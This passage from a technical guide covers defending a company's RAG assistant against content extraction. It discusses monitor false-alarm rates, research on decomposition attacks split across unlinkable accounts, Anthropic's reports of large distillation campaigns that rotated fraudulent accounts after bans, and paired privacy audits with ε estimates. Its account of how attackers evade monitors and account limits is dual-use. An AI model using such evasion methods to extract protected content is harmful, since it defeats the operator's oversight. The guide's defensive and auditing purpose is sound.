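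The operator of a RAG system can see from its logs which passages each question retrieved, evidence that Brown and colleagues did not use. A monitor could track the growth in the number of different passages retrieved without interpreting the wording of the questions. That might work better than judging the text, but the company would have to test it on its own staff's requests first.

### Why most alarms are false

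Even an accurate monitor flags mostly honest people when attackers are rare. Suppose a public product has a million accounts, of which 100 belong to people extracting its content. If the monitor flags 95% of those accounts and 0.1% of the rest, it flags 95 extractors' accounts and about 1,000 honest ones. About 9% of the flagged accounts then belong to extractors.

For half of the flagged accounts to belong to extractors, the monitor could wrongly flag only about 1 honest account in 10,500. Adding a second check is usually easier. If a human reviewer recognises 80% of the flagged extractors and clears 95% of the honest accounts, 76 extractors and 50 honest accounts remain, so about 60% of the remaining accounts belong to extractors. The reviewer needs different evidence from the monitor's, such as the person's job. Otherwise, a new employee who was flagged for reading broadly would look just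 as suspicious to the reviewer.

The result also depends on how common extraction is. If one of the company's 300 employees is extracting documents, the same monitor would on average flag 0.95 extractors and 0.3 honest employees, so about three in four alarms would be correct. If nobody is extracting documents, every alarm is false. The company doesn't know which is the case, so an alarm should lead to a conversation rather than an automatic penalty.

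### When accounts cannot be linked

Monitoring becomes much harder when the service can't tell which accounts belong together. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) study how well any defender could do in this situation. They assume a defender that sees all past requests, knows which of them the service can connect to each other, and may even know exactly what each answer would provide. The only thing the defender can't see is who combines the answers afterwards.

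Suppose 50 employees have each seen a random 5% of the market report in the course of their work. Together they have probably seen about 92% of it. The company's logs would look the same if all 50 were passing their quotations to one person. If the company stopped quoting the report once the combined total reached some limit, it would cut off all 50 whether or not they were colluding.

According to Sun and colleagues, a useful defence is possible if honest requests for the same material come from familiar accounts and hostile ones come from new accounts. The service can then treat a new account as a warning sign. If honest and hostile requests both come from new accounts that look alike, more protection necessarily means more false blocks. When attackers get only one attempt, the lowest rate of successful attacks that any defender can achieve is

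1 − b/d,

where b is the share of comparable honest requests that the defender blocks, and d is the share it would have to block to stop every attack. In one test, with one honest request for each hostile one, d was about 25%. Halving the number of successful attacks would therefore mean refusing about one in eight of these honest requests. A defender who refused only 1% of them would still let 96% of the attacks succeed.

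The team then tested ten policies on 91 programming tasks and 11,393 honest requests for the same kinds of help. Each policy could block at most 1% of these honest requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. None of the ten stopped the attacks while staying within both limits, even though one had exact information about what each request would provide. On kinds of task that were new to the defences, at least 99% of attacks succeeded at the first attempt. The formula's assumption of a single attempt also favours the defender, because recognising familiar accounts no longer helps once attackers can try again after a refusal.

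These rates come from programming tasks and do not predict how much of a knowledge base would leak. The argument still applies to knowledge bases, because it depends only on what the service can see, not on the subject of the requests.

Better analysis of the same logs can't overcome this limit. Sun and colleagues instead recommend linking identities reliably, making new ones harder to create, and controlling how people use the answers. The company already does the first two to some extent, since each employee has one account and can't simply create another. A public product with free registration does neither. Even the company can't see when employees share answers outside the assistant.

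### Large-scale copying of Claude

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has described campaigns that used thousands of accounts at once. The operators were not after a document collection. They collected Claude's answers, and in some cases its hidden reasoning, to train other models to do the same things, which is known as distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, attributes over 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three Chinese laboratories. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) gives larger figures for later campaigns:

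| Company named by Anthropic | Period in 2026 | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that Anthropic had earlier accused Alibaba of conducting 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That period overlaps with the one in the September report, so adding the two figures together could count some exchanges twice.

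All of these figures come from Anthropic. A Reuters report in The Business Times, *Anthropic blocks Russian hackers, Chinese AI labs accused of misusing Claude* (2026), repeats the Alibaba figures as allegations and adds that Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The report confirms that Anthropic made the claims but does not verify them. Anthropic also competes with the companies it names, and in its February post it used the campaigns to argue for export controls.

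If the figures are right, a limit of 50 questions a day per account would have slowed the campaigns without preventing them. The 16 million exchanges reported in the February post average about 670 per account, which an account could have sent in two weeks under that limit. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 860 per account. At 50 a day, it would have needed about 60,000 accounts to match that pace. How hard it is to create accounts therefore matters as much as the limit on each one. In February, Anthropic reported that a single network of resellers was running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

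Anthropic could link many of these accounts by what they had in common. In DeepSeek's case, this included shared payment methods, coordinated timing and identical traffic patterns. But when the company banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributed to Alibaba, the traffic soon moved to a second group. Anthropic says that it now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation so that it can act against all of them together.

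The reports describe only campaigns that Anthropic detected. They do not include the number of campaigns it may have missed or honest accounts it banned by mistake, so nobody can calculate a detection rate or false alarm rate from them. Campaigns whose accounts had nothing visible in common would be the least likely to appear.

Anthropic has also made Claude summarise its reasoning, so that copied transcripts are less useful for training, and it can require users to verify their identity when it sees signs of abuse. Verification makes each additional account harder for an attacker to obtain, while an honest user has to do it only once. In the example with a million accounts, where the monitor flags about ten honest accounts for every extractor, verification would be a fairer first response than a ban. But Anthropic bans accounts that fail the check, so an honest user without suitable documents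 could still lose access.

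## Testing the product with and without the protected content

After setting up permission checks, neutral refusals and limits on quotation, the company needs to test whether they work together. A paired test covers all signals at once, whereas checking them one at a time could miss a leak in a signal nobody thought of. The assessor runs two copies of the product, identical except that one lacks a protected document such as the merger file, and questions both from an account without permission to open that document. An observer then reads the responses without knowing which copy produced them and guesses whether that copy had the document.

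The test suits content that should not affect the product's responses at all. It doesn't suit the licensed market report, because staff are allowed to have the report's facts, so the copy of the product with the report should answer differently from the copy without it. For the report, the company should measure how much of the wording the product reproduces.

### Where the method comes from

Researchers developed this kind of test to check claims of differential privacy. A proof sets an upper limit on what a system can leak, and a successful attack shows that it leaks at least a certain amount. If that amount exceeds the limit, either the proof or the software is wrong.

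Earlier machine learning audits examined how models are trained. In *Auditing Private Prediction*, Chadha, Jagielski and colleagues (2024) proposed the first framework for auditing systems that add privacy protection when they answer. They prepared two datasets that differed in one record, queried the system on each, and tried to tell from the answers which dataset it had used. They applied this method to four systems that collect votes from many models or records, add noise to the counts and return the winner.

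Observers who chose their own queries learned much more than observers limited to ordinary ones. With ordinary queries, PATE, one of the systems, leaked almost nothing. PromptPATE, which puts private examples into language model prompts much as RAG does with passages, still leaked significantly under ordinary queries when the differing record was designed to sway many answers. Observers who chose their queries always repeated a single query many times, so Chadha and colleagues note that reusing a stored answer would limit this kind of leak. They also caution that the low figures for ordinary queries may partly reflect weak attacks.

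*ContextLeak* (Choi, Cao and colleagues, 2025), a later study, tested a setup closer to a company assistant, in which language models had private examples in their prompts. In each run, the researchers inserted a planted record with probability one half, then guessed from the output whether it was there. In the strongest defence they tested, GPT-5 inspected each output and replaced it with "None" if it found a leak. With this defence, guesses based on a general attempt to extract private data were roughly as accurate as chance. Questions written for the planted record still fully revealed its presence on all three models tested, because guessing correctly required only a measurable change in the output, not the private text itself.

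### Setting up the two copies

The assessor first decides what counts as one secret. Zhang (2026), in *From One Query to Many*, points out that privacy guarantees for RAG usually cover one document, so they protect a person with many records less well. Similarly, if the knowledge base in a paired test holds five drafts of the merger plan and the assessor removes only the latest from one copy, both copies still describe the merger, and the observer may see no difference.

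The test can't detect a secret that someone works out from documents open to all staff, because both copies contain them.

Some of the protected documents should be planted and contain invented facts, such as a merger with a company that doesn't exist. The model can't have learned these facts in training, and no other document repeats them. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) observes that developers can also inspect invented records without exposing anyone. The study looks for planted records that are both identifiable and natural. A string of random characters is easy to recognise in a reply, but a filter may treat it differently from a real salary. The assessor should plant documents only in the test copies, because a colleague who found one in the live product might believe it.

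The selection should include the documents most likely to leak. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) re-examined five defences for image classifiers and found that the original evaluations had underestimated leakage by an order of magnitude, partly because they averaged over all records. If a system always exposes one person but protects everyone else, its average leakage is low and falls further as the dataset grows. The company should therefore report results for each document separately. If one of twenty documents appears to leak much more than the others, the assessor should repeat the test on it, because the worst of twenty results may be partly due to chance.

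### Choosing questions and a query budget

Ordinary questions can come from a sample of what staff really ask. The test also needs adaptive questions, which depend on earlier replies. The two copies may then get different questions, so the observer has to compare whole sessions instead of matching replies one by one.

The assessor should also use a board member's account to ask the same questions of the copy that has the document. If the questions don't bring up the merger file even for a board member, a clean result for ordinary staff is very weak evidence that the file is protected. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026), which audits whether AI providers train on users' private documents, similarly matches its questions to planted documents and confirms that the system retrieved them.

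The query budget should match what a real employee could ask, perhaps 50 questions in a session. The assessor should also fix the number of sessions in advance, because someone who stops when the results look good will understate the leak. With 200 sessions for each of the two copies, the test needs 20,000 questions.

Both copies should use the live product's settings. *DCMI* (2025) compared a membership attack's scores when the system retrieved one document per question and when it retrieved four. With four, the scores for stored and absent documents overlapped much more. A test that retrieves one document per question could therefore make a leak look clearer than it is in a product that retrieves four.

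### Recording and scoring

The assessor records everything the user's device receives, including the answer and its length, citations, links, error codes, suggested questions, and the time to the first and last word. In one experiment in *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026), the language model generally refused to answer random strings, but the system still returned the passages it had retrieved. An assessor who logged only the answers would have seen mostly refusals and missed those passages.

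Some signals immediately reveal which copy replied. If only the copy with the merger file can show the file's title as a source, an observer who sees that title knows the reply came from that copy. Zhang shows that a system that always displays the original documents it retrieves cannot satisfy any useful differential privacy guarantee, however large ε is.

The assessor needs a scoring rule to detect less obvious differences. A strong language model can read the sessions for meaning, while a simple statistical program compares lengths, delays and refusal counts. The assessor develops the rule on half of the questions and planted documents, then stops changing it and reports its accuracy only on the other half. Without this separation, chance differences can look like leaks. If the assessor checks 20 independent signals that carry no information, and each has a 5% chance of appearing to differ,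 there is a 64% chance that at least one will.

The rule should also specify which direction of difference counts as a sign that the document is present. *Mind the Hook* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) reports that one defence reduced a membership attack's score from 70.5 to 8.2, where 50 means guessing. The paper doesn't count this as protection, because the attack then ranked stored documents below absent ones. Reversing the ranking on those documents would have given a score of 91.8.

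### An example with refusals

Suppose the company's assistant refuses 12% of questions when the merger file is present and 3% when it is absent. An observer who sees one reply does best to guess "present" after a refusal and "absent" otherwise. At even odds, this guess is right with probability

½ × 0.12 + ½ × 0.97 = 0.545,

or 54.5% of the time, which hardly beats tossing a coin.

After 50 questions, the observer can expect 6 refusals with the file and 1.5 without it. If the replies are independent, the number of refusals follows a binomial distribution. With a cut-off of four or more refusals for saying "present", the observer is right in 86.5% of sessions with the file and 93.7% of sessions without it, an average of about 90%. The table gives the best cut-off for sessions of different lengths.

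| Questions | Refusals needed to guess "present" | Guesses that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 54.5% |
| 10 | 1 | 73% |
| 20 | 2 | 80% |
| 50 | 4 | 90% |
| 100 | 7 | 97% |

These figures don't apply to one question repeated 50 times if the assistant always responds to it in the same way.

### Estimating ε from the results

The company can express the result as an estimate of ε, the limit that differential privacy places on how much one document can change the probabilities of the replies. Here the true and false positive rates (TPR and FPR) are the shares of runs, with and without the document respectively, in which the observer says "present". If δ is zero, a system that satisfies differential privacy must keep TPR below e^ε × FPR. It must also keep 1 − FPR below e^ε × (1 − TPR), which applies the same limit to guesses of "absent". Therefore ε must be at least

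max{ ln(TPR / FPR), ln((1 − FPR) / (1 − TPR)) }.

For a single question, the refusal rates are 12% with the file and 3% without. If the company knew these rates exactly, it could conclude that ε is at least ln 4, or about 1.4. But it has only 200 runs per copy. If it sees 24 refusals with the file and 6 without, the true rates could plausibly be as close as 7.8% and 6.4%. These are Clopper–Pearson limits, the kind Chadha and colleagues use. Each has at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong, so both hold with at least 95% confidence. Using these limits, the estimated lower bound on ε falls to ln(7.8 / 6.4), or about 0.2.

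The same number of runs is much more informative if each run is a session of 50 questions:

| One run | "Present" with the file | "Present" without it | ε from the raw rates | ε after sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 question | 24 of 200 | 6 of 200 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| 50 questions | 173 of 200 | 13 of 200 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

The second row gives ε for the whole session. Multiplying the one-question estimate by 50 would give about 69, which describes how much more likely the file makes 50 refusals in a row. That event is too rare to help the company judge its risk. Chadha and colleagues also warn that adding up lower estimates from separate queries is invalid when δ is above zero. The assessor should estimate ε from complete sessions.

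Two hundred runs can't show a very large ε either. Even if the observer guessed correctly every time, the estimate of ε would be only about 4.0 after allowing for sampling error. Detecting very small leaks takes far more runs. Chadha and colleagues needed about 100 million experiments per query, which was practical only because they simulated most of the process.

*SnapAudit* (Xia, Liu and Xiong, 2025) reduces the computation by collecting 10,000 to 50,000 model outputs before the privacy noise is added, then simulating the noise hundreds of thousands of times. Its audits found two design flaws. A standard formula gave too little noise when ε was large, and another method miscalculated the noise needed when all the private examples were in one group. The shortcut works only if the noise is added in a separate step, so the company could use it to test a product that claims differential privacy,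 but not its present assistant.

### How the test can mislead

A fixed list of questions understates what a determined employee could learn, and a supplier who knows the list can tune the product to pass it. Li and colleagues used fixed sets of questions in their own audit and acknowledge that stronger adaptive attackers would plausibly extract more. A fixed list is still useful for comparing two versions of a product, but conclusions about safety also require new and adaptive questions.

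Scoring only exact text can make a weak defence look complete. In one experiment by Li and colleagues, a filter removed every email address from the replies, but the number of people's names per run was 6.15, compared with 4.00 without the filter. Another defence replaced real names with ones from a fixed list. It appeared to eliminate names, but the scoring program ignored every name on that list, so the program would have reported success whatever happened to the real names.

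A test with planted email addresses gave firmer evidence about that second defence. Li and colleagues put 50 addresses into a small knowledge base and ran the attack three times. They recovered 53 of a possible 150 without the defence and none with it. The result applies only to email addresses and to their simplified version of a published defence.

They also found that three other defences in their benchmark changed only the retrieval scores, because the code meant to protect the replies was an unfinished placeholder that returned the text unchanged. These defences affected the results of the membership attack but did not reduce the number of names and addresses in the replies. Before interpreting a score, the assessor should check in the code or logs that the defence acts on the signal being measured.

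Replies that aren't independent make the evidence look stronger than it is. Xia and colleagues found that a model set to choose its most likely words gave nearly identical outputs to the same prompt, so they repeated each experiment with fresh planted records. If the company asks 20 questions 10 times each, it has 200 replies but less than 200 replies' worth of evidence. A common approximation for the effective number is

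n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of replies, m is the number of repeats per question and ρ is the correlation between repeats. With ρ = 0.5, the 200 replies are worth about 36 independent ones.

An update between runs can create a difference unrelated to the document. If the assessor tests one copy on Monday and the other on Thursday, and the supplier releases a more cautious model on Wednesday, the second copy may refuse more often only because it runs the new model. To avoid this, the assessor should test both copies in the same period, choose the copy for each session at random, and record the model and index versions. Each session should start without conversation history or stored answers from earlier sessions. As a further check, the assessor can run the test on two copies that both contain the document. The observer should then be right only about half the time.

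Some companies can't run a second copy of a large product. *Observational Auditing of Label Privacy* (Kalemaj, Melis and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids altering the data. It generates plausible substitutes for hidden values and tests whether an attacker can tell them from the real ones. The method concerns labels used to train models, but an assessor could adapt it by asking an observer to use the live product's replies to pick the true closing site from six candidates. The false sites have to be as believable as the true one. If only one of the six is losing money, the observer may pick it without any help from the assistant, and the test will overstate the leak. A weak observer will make the test understate it.

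A test can find no leak even when the product has one. If neither copy refuses any of 200 questions, the true refusal rate with the document could still be about 1.5%. At that rate, an employee who asked 50 questions would have about a 53% chance of seeing at least one refusal. If refusals never occur without the document, a single refusal reveals that the document is present. The report should state the questions, the budget, the observer and the smallest difference the test could have detected.

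### When to test again

A result applies to the product as it was during the test. The company should repeat the affected part after any of these changes:

| Change | Why the old result may no longer hold |
|---|---|
| A new language model, or an update to the current one | Refusals and wording may depend on the documents in new ways |
| A new embedding model, passage length, similarity threshold or number of passages per question | Different documents reach the model |
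| A change to access rights or to the software that checks them | Closed documents may enter searches |
| New citations, previews, suggested questions or progress displays | Users see signals that the test did not record |
| A rewritten system prompt or refusal message | The model may avoid or refuse different subjects |
| Conversation memory, web search or another new tool | Content can travel by a new route or build up over time |
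| A higher question limit | The tested query budget is too small |
| A new kind of protected document | The planted documents may no longer resemble the real ones |

A supplier may update a hosted model without telling its customers. The company can watch for this by running a small fixed set of questions on the test copies every week. A change in the refusal rate, reply length or citations would be a reason to repeat the full test, even if the weekly check finds no leak.
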